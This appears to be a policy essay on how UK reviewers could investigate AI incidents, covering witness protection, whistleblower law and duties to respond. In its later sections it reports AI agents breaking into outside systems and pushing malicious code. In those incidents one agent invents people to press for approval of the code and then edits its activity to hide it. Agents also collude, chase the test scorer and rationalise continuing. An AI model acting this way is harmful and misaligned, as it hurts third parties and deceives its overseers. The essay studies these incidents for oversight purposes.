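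Nobody appears to have measured whether staff spoke more openly after October 2023. Measuring this would be hard because protection and compulsion began on the same day. The maternity programme, which moved to the Care Quality Commission without the new protection, might be a useful comparison. For now, the case for a statutory safe space depends mostly on experience in transport and on the reasonable assumption that people say more when their words are less likely to be used against them.

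Courts can order the disclosure of material even when statute protects it. In 2023 the judge trying Alfred Dorris, the driver in the 2016 Croydon tram crash, ordered rail accident investigators to release some protected material. The UK Inquest Law Blog's *Accessing protected AIB material in a criminal trial* describes the disclosure as extremely narrow, just enough for expert witnesses to tell the jury the whole truth. After the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, the High Court let police have film from the cockpit but refused them the pilot's statements to accident investigators, reasoning that people would stop talking to investigators if such statements reached the police. English judges have therefore protected interviews more strongly than recordings. This could matter for an AI incident, where the agents' transcripts are closer to the cockpit film and the engineers' interviews to the pilot's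 statements.

Witnesses also need to trust the organisation that holds their evidence. In 2025 a government-commissioned review proposed moving HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can punish them. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that patient safety managers doubted whether staff would still trust the safe space, although ministers had said the legal protection would stay. The government dropped the plan in October 2026. AISI would face less of this suspicion than a regulator if it interviewed witnesses to an AI incident, but developers' staff might be wary of its working relationship with their employers.

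### The objection from patients and families

Patients and families have argued that a safe space protects institutions from the people they have harmed. Peter Walsh, then chief executive of the patients' charity Action against Medical Accidents, made this argument to Parliament in June 2018, describing the draft bill as a ban on openness (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence*, 2018). The bill had many exceptions but none for the patient or family, who would also be unable to use the final report in a negligence claim. He expected families to respond by hiring the best lawyer they could find at the start, which would make hospitals more defensive.

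Scott Morrish, whose son Sam died after avoidable failures in his care, disagreed at the same hearing. He thought a national investigator needed a safe space to find out what had happened, and that families would benefit because the report would contain everything relevant. But he opposed giving the same protection to local hospital investigations. AvMA's *Wholly misconceived” safe space proposals rejected by Joint Select Committee* records that the parliamentary committee took a similar view, calling safe spaces run by hospital trusts "wholly misconceived". The government removed them from the bill.

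Morrish's distinction seems right and useful for AI. A company that has its lawyers investigate an incident already has something like a local safe space, because legal privilege can keep the lawyers' interviews from victims and regulators. Giving an independent investigator similar protection is easier to defend, provided the report sets out all the relevant facts and victims can still get the underlying logs and messages through the usual legal routes.

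Walsh's objection is strongest when the question is who was responsible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two often need opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an organisation that might fine them. A minister commissioning a review of an AI incident would probably want both learning and accountability, but might do better to leave liability to the courts.

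### What would stop an AI employee from talking

Confidentiality agreements are the obvious obstacle to these interviews. Almost everyone at a frontier AI developer signs one, and it normally covers internal research, security and unreleased models, which are most of what an investigator would ask about. Until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel even the earned equity of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees who later gave evidence to MPs, declined to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never cancelled anyone's earned equity.

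Current employees still have a lot to lose. Much of their pay comes as shares that they receive over several years, and anyone who is dismissed loses the shares they have not yet received. Where the shares are not publicly traded, the company can also control when staff sell them. Engineers can recognise these risks even if the company never threatens them. Some also hold visas tied to their jobs and might have to leave the country if they were dismissed.

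Trade secrets can be hard to separate from the facts of an incident. An engineer who explains why a monitoring system missed an agent's behaviour may have to explain how the system works. American federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, but only if they tell a lawyer or a federal, state or local official. This immunity would not cover disclosures to a British reviewer, who is neither.

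Company lawyers can inhibit a witness even if they say nothing, because the company will learn whatever they hear, so Kirkup's rule that companions must stay silent would not solve this. A reviewer should ask the company to keep its lawyers out of the room and to pay for independent ones whom the witnesses choose. The company may still tell staff not to repeat what they said to its own lawyers. That restriction can be legitimate, but it does not cover the underlying facts. METR's interviews at OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, which is much safer for staff to discuss than managers' decisions.

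American litigation could expose confidential interviews, a risk that few NHS witnesses have to consider. A court order can override a promise of confidentiality, as happened at Boston College. Its researchers had recorded interviews with former paramilitaries about the conflict in Northern Ireland, promising to keep them secret until the speakers died. In 2011 the British authorities asked for some of the recordings for a murder investigation. American courts ordered the college to comply, and police in Northern Ireland received several of the interviews. That request came from prosecutors, but parties to American civil lawsuits can also demand documents and question witnesses under oath long before trial, and OpenAI already faces several lawsuits.

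### What whistleblower law protects

British whistleblower protection comes mainly from the Employment Rights Act 1996. The Act covers workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or a cover-up of one of these. It applies even if the problem occurred abroad. An employer who punishes a worker for a protected disclosure may have to pay unlimited compensation, and a confidentiality agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent such a disclosure.

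The Act protects workers most readily when they tell their employer, and fairly readily when they tell one of the officials on a government list, most of whom are regulators. Britain has no frontier AI regulator to put on that list. A non-statutory reviewer is neither an employer nor a listed official, so workers who speak to one must meet extra conditions to be protected. They must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. In most cases they must also have told their employer already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Finally, a tribunal must think that it was reasonable to go to the reviewer.

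Reviewers could make more use of a simpler route. If an employer authorises a procedure for raising concerns with someone outside the company, the law treats a worker who uses it as having told the employer. An AI company could authorise staff to raise concerns with the reviewer in a single email, and the extra conditions would no longer apply.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under it, developers may not prevent employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself, or punish them for doing so. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It defines catastrophic risk as the possibility that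 a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers might fall far below that threshold.

An older section of California's Labor Code, 1102.5, protects employees more generally, provided they reasonably believe that they are revealing a breach of state or federal law or regulations. It covers information given to a government agency or to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". The section does not specify whether a foreign public body counts, so an engineer would be unwise to rely on it when giving information to one.

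### Two engineers and one ignored warning

Suppose an AI company's agents escape from a test and break into a hospital supplier's computers. Two of the company's engineers, one in London and one in San Francisco, had each told a manager to stop the test, but the manager let it continue. A British minister commissions a review, and both engineers tell the reviewer about their warnings.

The London engineer is in a reasonably good position. The events suggest a crime or a breach of a legal obligation, and the engineer has already told the employer. A tribunal would probably find it reasonable to speak in confidence to a reviewer appointed by a minister, certainly more so than to a newspaper. The company could still dismiss the engineer and defend the dismissal afterwards. If the American parent company had granted the engineer's shares, recovering their value could require a separate claim.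 An engineer who had only seen a colleague's warning go unanswered would need to show a reasonable fear of retaliation or of evidence being destroyed.

The San Francisco engineer has much less protection for the same conversation. SB 53 may protect the original warning to the manager, if the engineer's job and the danger both qualify, but it does not cover the British interview. Section 1102.5 might cover the interview if a court accepted the reviewer as a public body. The safest course would be to report the matter to California's attorney general before the interview. If the company later dismissed the engineer, it would have to explain why this was not retaliation for the report. The interview might still breach the confidentiality agreement.

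The company could fix most of this with a letter releasing both engineers from their confidentiality agreements for the review and promising that taking part would not affect their jobs or shares. A reviewer should ask for the letter before the first interview, and say publicly if the company refuses. However, the letter would not bind anyone else who wanted the interview notes.

| Who wants the notes | How they could try | Likely result |
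|---|---|---|
| The hospital supplier, suing in England | Ask the court to order the reviewer to disclose them | Possible if the ignored warning is central to the case |
| British police | Ask a judge for an order | Fairly likely in a serious case |
| A journalist | Make a freedom of information request to the department | Unlikely, unless the department chooses to publish |
| A party to an American lawsuit | Ask an English court for help through the American court | Possible for specific documents, but not for a general search |

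An American litigant might not need the notes, because lawyers could question the San Francisco engineer under oath about the warning and what the reviewer had heard. Questioning the London engineer would take longer, because an English court would normally have to order it.

The reviewer should also be careful about travelling. A reviewer who carried the notes to San Francisco could be served with a subpoena there, much as Parliament's officials found Ted Kramer at his London hotel. The reviewer might claim immunity as a foreign government's investigator, but it would be safer to interview the engineer by video and keep the notes in London. Taking fewer notes would reduce the risk further, but it would also leave less evidence to check if the company later denied that the warning was given.

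## Who has to respond to the findings

A duty to respond obliges the recipients of a review's recommendations to answer publicly, usually by a deadline, but they can reject a recommendation if they explain why. British reviewers almost never get the power to impose a duty to comply, which would remove that choice. This is sensible, because a reviewer has usually studied one failure closely and may have a poor idea of what a remedy would cost or disrupt elsewhere. After an AI incident, the realistic aim is a prompt and specific answer from whoever can fix the problem.

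### What ministers owe

No general law requires ministers to answer a non-statutory review, or even a statutory inquiry. They usually do so because Parliament and the press expect it, but they choose when to reply. The government took about a year to reply in full to Cumberlege's report on medicines and mesh, and nearly two years to reply to the James inquiry into Ian Paterson.

In September 2024, a House of Lords committee complained that the government has no obligation to act on an inquiry's report or give reasons for rejecting recommendations, and that nobody systematically checks whether it carries out the ones it accepts (UK Parliament's summary, *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*). An inquiry cannot press ministers to act because it ceases to exist when it reports. The committee wanted the government to reply within three months and a new parliamentary committee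 to monitor its responses.

The government accepted only part of this. The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) argued that costing a policy and getting departments to agree can take more than three months, and noted that an earlier government had thought six months more realistic. The government agreed that replies should state which recommendations it accepts, but it left the decision on the monitoring committee to Parliament and would not commit to legislation. Six months is defensible for a change to NHS policy, but an AI company could release several models in that time.

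Not much has changed since. According to Civil Service World, Lord Norton told the Lords in April 2025 that there was still no way to ensure that anyone acted on recommendations, even accepted ones. The government has set up a web page to track recommendations, but McKee and colleagues found in December 2025 that it had progress dashboards for only four inquiries and otherwise just linked to reports.

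The Hillsborough Law may not fill the gap. The long title on UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page, which sets out the bill's purposes, covers candour towards inquiries but does not mention responding to their recommendations. When the bill returned to the Commons, MPs tabled New Clause 5, an amendment to make ministers review the case for an independent body to follow up recommendations. *Public Office (Accountability) Bill 2025* (2026), a briefing by INQUEST, a charity that works with bereaved families, supported the amendment on behalf of 36 organisations. But the amendment's text, as given in Westminster Brief, mentions only the actions of public authorities, so the review need not have considered private companies.

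Sir Brian Langstaff's partial solution in the infected blood inquiry was to keep it open after his main report and monitor what ministers did. He interpreted his terms of reference as allowing this because they included the "nature, adequacy and timeliness" of the government's response. McKee and colleagues note that not every inquiry could do the same, because he relied on that wording. A minister commissioning an AI review could copy the idea without a new law by asking the reviewer to return after a year and report on what the company had done.

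### Recommendations that require an answer

Some other British investigators do have a right to a reply:

| Source of the recommendation | Who must answer | Deadline | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coroner | Anyone the coroner sends the report to | 56 days, unless the coroner extends it | The judiciary can name the recipient online |
| Air Accidents Investigation Branch | The organisation addressed | 90 days | The branch can publicise it |
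| Health Services Safety Investigations Body | The organisation addressed | Set by the investigators | The investigators can publicise it |
| Commons select committee | The government, by convention | Two months | The committee can press the minister |

Coroners offer the closest model for AI companies. Under the statute quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths*, a coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must write to any "person" who may have the power to reduce it. That includes private companies. In July 2025 a coroner sent a report to Alexandra Homes Ltd, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Prevention of Future Death Reports*. Coroners can evidently write to companies with headquarters abroad too, as one did in 2022 to Meta, Pinterest and other technology companies after the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen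 a great deal of material about self-harm online.

Under *Action to prevent other deaths*, part of the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013, the recipient's reply must either describe the action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes none. This is a form of "comply or explain", an approach better known from the UK's corporate governance code for listed companies.

Unlike coroners, air accident investigators must tell the sender of a reply whether they consider it adequate and, if they disagree with it, why. Rules that Britain kept after leaving the EU give them 60 days from receiving the reply to do so. A manufacturer that sends a vague but reassuring reply can therefore expect specialists to object. The investigators cannot order changes themselves, but an aviation regulator may agree with them and order the manufacturer to change its aircraft.

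By convention, only the government has to respond to a select committee's report, and it has two months to do so. The Commons business committee published its report on AI in November 2026, so the government's response would normally be due in January 2027. The AI companies that gave evidence to the committee do not have to respond.

### Whether replies lead to action

Replies to coroners are often late or missing. The law firm TLT cites an academic tracker that showed 25.2% of replies as overdue on 1 July 2025. INQUEST cites a 2023 analysis, using such a tracker, that put the figure at 29%. Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* refers to research in which 62% of reports about maternal deaths received no response.

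Some of these figures probably overstate how often people ignore coroners, because researchers mostly have to rely on what appears online, and some replies may be received but not published. The judiciary checks with coroners' offices to compile its own list of missing replies, and its totals are much lower. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) cites the Chief Coroner's count that 16 reports issued in 2024 still had at least one reply outstanding. The Chief Coroner had hoped that being listed would be a "badge of dishonour" that prompted people to answer. It may have worked on most of them, but Clyde & Co found two replies that were apparently two years late.

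Coroners have no power to enforce action or punish a missing or poor reply, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2026). TLT notes that they also have no power to test an organisation's claim that it has already made the necessary changes.

A prompt reply also doesn't guarantee action. In March 2013, after the inquests into six deaths in a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in London, the coroner asked the government to make its fire safety guidance clearer. The minister replied within two months and promised a new edition in 2016 or 2017, but nobody had the job of checking on progress in the meantime. The new edition had not appeared by June 2017, when the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. The later inquiry found that the department had no system for recording such recommendations and tracking what it had done about them.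 INQUEST cites this failure in arguing for independent oversight.

A duty to respond is useful mainly because it puts a position on the record that someone can check later. Checking matters at least as much as the deadline, and the UK does it poorly. Of 68 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017, only six led to a select committee examining what the government had done, according to Institute for Government research cited by INQUEST.

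### Who can act after an AI incident

A health secretary can respond to a report on an NHS trust and tell the trust to act on it. A minister can also respond to a report on a private AI company, but cannot carry out most of its recommendations. The company can, but it has no duty to respond. The duty to respond to a coroner's report would help only if someone had died, and nobody died in the incidents of summer 2026.

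OpenAI's correspondence with Greg Casar, a US congressman, gives some idea of how a company responds when it has no duty to. Casar wrote on 10 August to ask about the July incidents and request the logs. OpenAI replied three weeks later, faster than most British ministers do. But in *August 31, 2026 response to letter sent on August 10, 2026* (Casar, 2026), Casar complained that the company had not released the logs, had referred him to its published reports, and had left nine sets of questions unanswered, including how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. Casar is a critic of the company, and there may be good security reasons not to publish raw logs. Even so, the reply shows why a deadline isn't enough. Under the coroners' formula, OpenAI would have had to give a reason for each refusal.

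British ministers have been answering the questions about AI incidents. In September Onwurah gave Narayan two weeks to explain what incident reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Those are sensible questions for a minister, who can propose a law, but a minister cannot say what OpenAI will change in its test environments.

A reviewer can reduce the problem by addressing each recommendation to a named organisation. If a review of a future incident found that the company had deleted many of the relevant records, the reviewer could recommend that the company keep complete logs of every agent run for two years, and separately that the government require the same from its AI suppliers. The minister would then be expected, if only by custom, to respond to the second recommendation, but the company would still decide whether to respond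 to the first.

The company might reasonably object to storing everything for two years, because customers' agents handle private documents and the stored logs would be expensive to keep and attractive to hackers. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the company protested that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. Logs of the company's own tests raise much less of a privacy problem, and all the incidents that Narayan described to Parliament arose in testing or development. Under a duty to respond, the company might therefore reasonably accept two years for internal runs and propose 30 days for customers'.

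Suppose the review reports on 1 March 2027. Without special arrangements, the minister might reply by September, welcome the recommendation and promise to discuss it with the industry. The company could keep deleting its logs without having to defend the decision. Three remedies could change this.

### A promise before the review starts

The quickest remedy is for the company to publish a letter alongside the terms of reference, promising to answer every recommendation in the format used for replies to coroners. If it also accepted the same 56-day deadline, its chief executive would have to reply by 26 April 2027.

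Just after an incident, the company wants to look responsible and does not yet know what the reviewer will recommend, so it has little to gain by refusing. Once the report is out, its lawyers will know which recommendations are expensive, and it will have more reason to refuse. The letter should also let the reviewer assess the company's planned fixes, which OpenAI kept outside METR's scope.

If the company did not reply by 26 April, the minister could announce that it had broken its promise, and journalists could easily report this, but there would probably be no legal consequence. The company could make the promise binding under English law by signing it as a deed, but the government would struggle to show that a late reply had lost it any money, so a court might award very little. A judge could perhaps order the company to reply, though few ministers would want to sue for that.

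An empty reply would be harder to deal with than silence. The company might write that it "takes log retention extremely seriously and continues to review its practices", and claim to have kept its promise. Someone with authority has to be able to call that inadequate. The easiest solution is to follow aviation's example and pay the reviewer to stay on for 60 days after the company replies, publish a judgement on the reply, and come back a year later.

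### A term in the agreement with AISI

The second remedy would put the promise into the company's working agreement with AISI. The company would have to answer recommendations from any review a minister commissioned, and send the reply to AISI by the same date. The advantage over a letter is that the duty would exist before any incident, so nobody would have to negotiate it during a crisis.

AISI could also check the company's answer in a way that coroners cannot. If the company said it was keeping its logs for two years, AISI's staff could pick 20 test runs from the previous spring and ask to see them. The agreement would have to allow this explicitly. The check would take an engineer a few days and would be far more informative than another letter.

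If a company did not respond, AISI could send a reminder, tell ministers, and ultimately suspend its cooperation. Suspension is a weak threat because AISI would lose access to the company's models. Officials might well decide that testing the next model mattered more than an overdue reply about logs, and they could be right.

The public might never learn that the company had missed its deadline. In January 2026 an MP asked which developers had given AISI access to their latest models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested. There are reasonable grounds for secrecy about testing, but they do not apply to whether a company has answered a published report. The term should therefore require AISI to publish the reply or announce that it has not received one.

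AISI would also have to become more responsive. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet MPs, and had then proposed a date when they were away. This is a small matter and may have been an oversight. But AISI is an institute of researchers, and somebody there would need to take responsibility for chasing companies for overdue replies, which is a different job from research.

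### A statutory duty to comply or explain

Parliament could instead pass an act requiring developers to respond to a review's findings. The act would need to define which companies it covered and which reviews triggered the duty, perhaps any review that a minister had formally designated. Its other terms could follow the coroners' regulation, giving companies 56 days to reply with either a timetable for action or reasons for taking none, and requiring the replies to be published. The duty would apply to every covered company, including any that had refused to cooperate with the review.

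The act should improve on the coroners' regulation by attaching a penalty to silence. For the log recommendation, the sequence might be:

1. The company has until 26 April to reply.
2. If it misses the date, an official sends a formal notice giving it another 14 days.
3. If it still does not answer, the official can fine it for each further day or ask a court to order a reply.
4. If it answers but refuses to keep the logs, it pays nothing, provided it gives specific reasons.

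Someone would have to run this process, perhaps a new AI regulator if Parliament created one. The fine would also have to be large enough to matter to the company.

The fourth step is the main weakness, because a determined company can explain every time instead of complying. British listed companies have had a similar option under their governance code for more than 30 years, and the regulator has often criticised them for vague, standardised explanations. Shareholders who dislike an explanation can vote against the directors, but the public has no such vote at an AI company, so the law would need to give someone the job of judging the company's explanations, as the air accident investigators do.

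It is harder to say whether Parliament should let the official order the company to keep its logs if it gives a poor explanation for not doing so. The company would then have to comply with the recommendation, not just respond to it. That may be justified for log retention, because keeping logs costs little compared with training a model and every later investigation would depend on them. If so, Parliament would do better to debate the rule and write it into law for all developers, since an order after one incident would bind only the company investigated.

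## What cannot be established without compulsion

When a company refuses to hand over evidence about an AI incident, some facts become much harder to establish than others. If AI agents break into another firm's computers, the victim can often describe the break-in without the developer's help. But only the developer and its staff know whether an engineer saw a warning the day before and ignored it.

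| Evidence | Who can supply it | What an investigator cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces left with victims and third parties | The victims, and the online services that the agents used | What happened outside the company, and sometimes that anything happened at all |
| Logs and transcripts | Whoever ran the agents, usually the developer | What happened inside the company, and whether it was part of a pattern |
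| The model itself | The developer, or a tester with access to it | Why the agents did it, and whether a newer model would do the same |
| Training data and history | The developer | Where the behaviour came from, and whether a fix deals with the cause |
| Internal messages, warnings and decisions | The developer and its staff | Who knew, when they knew, and what they decided |

The company's consent generally matters more towards the bottom of the table. Victims can speak without its permission, and an outside tester may have its own transcripts, but outsiders rarely have an independent source for the training history or staff messages.

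### Traces outside the company

According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack. So an investigator could have begun with Hugging Face's records even if OpenAI had refused to help.

AISI's own incident in July 2026 also left plenty of outside evidence. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent in a cybersecurity test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A human maintainer of the project rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure environment. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. All three could have described what they saw without permission from AISI or Anthropic, whose model was responsible.

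This evidence is useful only if somebody notices it and connects it with an AI company. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a security test. Anthropic did not identify the incident until August, while assembling transcripts of other incidents for METR. It then told those affected. The incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer if METR had not been due to receive those transcripts.

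An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal shows how little an investigator can do before learning of an incident. The portal held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the breach happened in June but that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

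For about three months, no Australian official knew there was anything to investigate, so none could have asked OpenAI for transcripts, interviewed its staff or requested that it keep the model. A power to compel evidence would have made no difference during that time. Only earlier detection by the portal's operators or an earlier report from OpenAI could have shortened the delay.

### What logs and transcripts add

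AISI ran the agents in its own incident, so it already held the transcripts. It had given seven models the same kind of task, finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It left internet access on and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, to see what the models could do at their most capable. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and then searched the transcripts.

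They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs.

In the worst run, the agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, submitted malicious code, and invented several people to press for its approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages inviting other agents to work with it, and later agents used the accounts and files it had left behind.

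GitHub's records could have shown what each account did, but the transcripts also showed that one agent controlled several of the accounts and had considered starting again under a new identity. They also showed that UK AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its permitted limits. UK AISI did not treat this as a full explanation, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

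OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack had a gap that no legal power could have filled. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, the company replaced the internal system that agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased the messages stored there. Agents used the new system to organise the attack a few days later. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement, and OpenAI assured the investigators that they were missing no critical steps from the period in between. That may be true, but nobody can now check the old messages to see whether agents had already developed methods they reused in the attack.

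The later messages were not completely secure either. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster running the message system. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

### Finding a pattern

To find out whether an incident was isolated, an investigator needs records from times when nothing seemed to be wrong. Companies have more reason to resist requests for these records, because such requests are expensive to meet and may reveal new incidents. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the question of whether an incident was isolated.

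Anthropic's own search shows why the breadth of the records matters:

1. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents.
2. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the Opus 4.6 incident.
3. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses.
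4. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this step picked out. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

If an investigator had asked Anthropic in early August for every transcript connected with the known incidents, the company could have complied fully and honestly, and the investigator would still have counted three incidents. A voluntary request usually covers only events that somebody already knows about, whereas a search for a pattern has to start from everything the company ran.

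Anthropic has since agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the periods in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, both sides can extend it, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. This arrangement is considerably better than a request for named files, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily.

AISI also scanned around 40,000 of its own old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A minister could order AISI to let an outsider repeat that search, but would need Anthropic's agreement to have an outsider search the company's records.

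### Why transcripts do not explain behaviour

The reasoning in a transcript may not be what caused the agent's actions. Anthropic learned this after its July report. In one of the three incidents, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic described the incident as closer to an operational failure, in which the model had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise.

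Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and regretted having made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

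Another of its incidents looked more reassuring at first. An internal research model had broken into outside accounts but stopped as soon as it realised they were real. In most of the reruns, however, the model kept attacking, so its restraint may have been luck. An investigator with every transcript but no access to the models could easily have reported both of these wrong explanations, with good evidence for them.

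### How AISI replayed its incident

AISI also still had access to Mythos 5. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published on 23 October, it summarised a study of why the model had attacked the open-source project. The full version, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describes the method:

1. The researchers took the transcript to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code.
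2. They had the model's earlier work condensed into a summary, as normally happens during long tasks, and removed misleading words such as "persona" from it.
3. They added up to 16 facts to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.
4. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.
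5. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the task's limits and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 facts. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They acknowledge that such an instruction would more often appear in the original prompt than in a summary, so this result may not show how the model treats ordinary instructions.

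This result weakens the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked a real person because it honestly thought the person was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was fictional. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured continuing the attack.

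They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or less. The behaviour therefore occurred in multiple runs and in models from more than one company.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has fixed the problem. The newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits people set. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behaved better because they were safer or because they recognised the test. So access to a model lets an investigator test possible causes, but it may not show whether a later model can be trusted.

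Another weakness of the study is that AISI was investigating its own incident. In August it said it intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still settling the scope. By the time of the replay study, it was sharing transcripts and access with METR for the review. METR does not appear to have published its review by early December 2026. For now, the public has analyses from AISI and Anthropic, which shared findings with each other as they worked.

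### The Hugging Face model

The investigators at OpenAI could not do anything like this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told them it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype never intended for release, so they could not use a customer's copy either.

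The investigators therefore could not test their finding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but METR understood that OpenAI had not used such a check. In a replay, the investigators could have told the agents this at the start and seen whether they still attacked. In another, they could have given the agents only solvable tasks. Without these experiments, they had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote. Anthropic made the same kind of inference in July and reached the wrong conclusion.

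A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a summary of the investigation, similarly complained that the team seemed unable to do any ablation experiments. These experiments remove one possible cause at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI did not say that it had deleted the model, so someone may still be able to run them.

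### Training history

Even a perfect replay cannot show how a model acquired its tendencies. One OpenAI researcher told the METR team that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in so readily. The investigators could not pursue this because the training was outside their scope. If the explanation is right, closing one message board would not remove the tendency.

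AISI faced the same obstacle even though it had good access to the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training.

Anthropic had all of this information and still found no definite cause. It examined its training data and production models back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples of biased reasoning in the training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests the training tasks had not directly encouraged it. Anthropic thinks newer training tasks explain the improvement in its later models, and has some experimental support for this.

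A power to demand training records might therefore produce millions of files without providing an answer. It would still let an outsider check whether Anthropic had looked in the right places and whether the evidence supported its preferred explanation. It could also answer narrower questions, such as whether a company had trained on a task after staff warned that it rewarded cheating.

### Who knew

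Internal messages are the hardest evidence to replace. For example, the public has only OpenAI's account of why its test continued after the alert of 27 June. If a manager had overruled someone that day, neither Hugging Face's logs nor a replay of the model would show it. An employee might tell an investigator, but would have to accept the risks of speaking and remember a conversation that the company could deny.

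UK AISI, a government body, acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A minister who wanted to know who had raised concerns, and when, could order AISI to open its files to a reviewer. The same reviewer would need permission to see a private company's files.

Investigators also have trouble asking for a particular message because they seldom know that it exists. Outsiders know that an AI company has a model and transcripts of its tests, but they rarely know whether an engineer wrote "we should stop this". Whether outsiders know that information exists is central to the economics of disclosure.

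### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed when a company's refusal to release evidence is good reason to think the evidence is damaging. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both analyse a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers.

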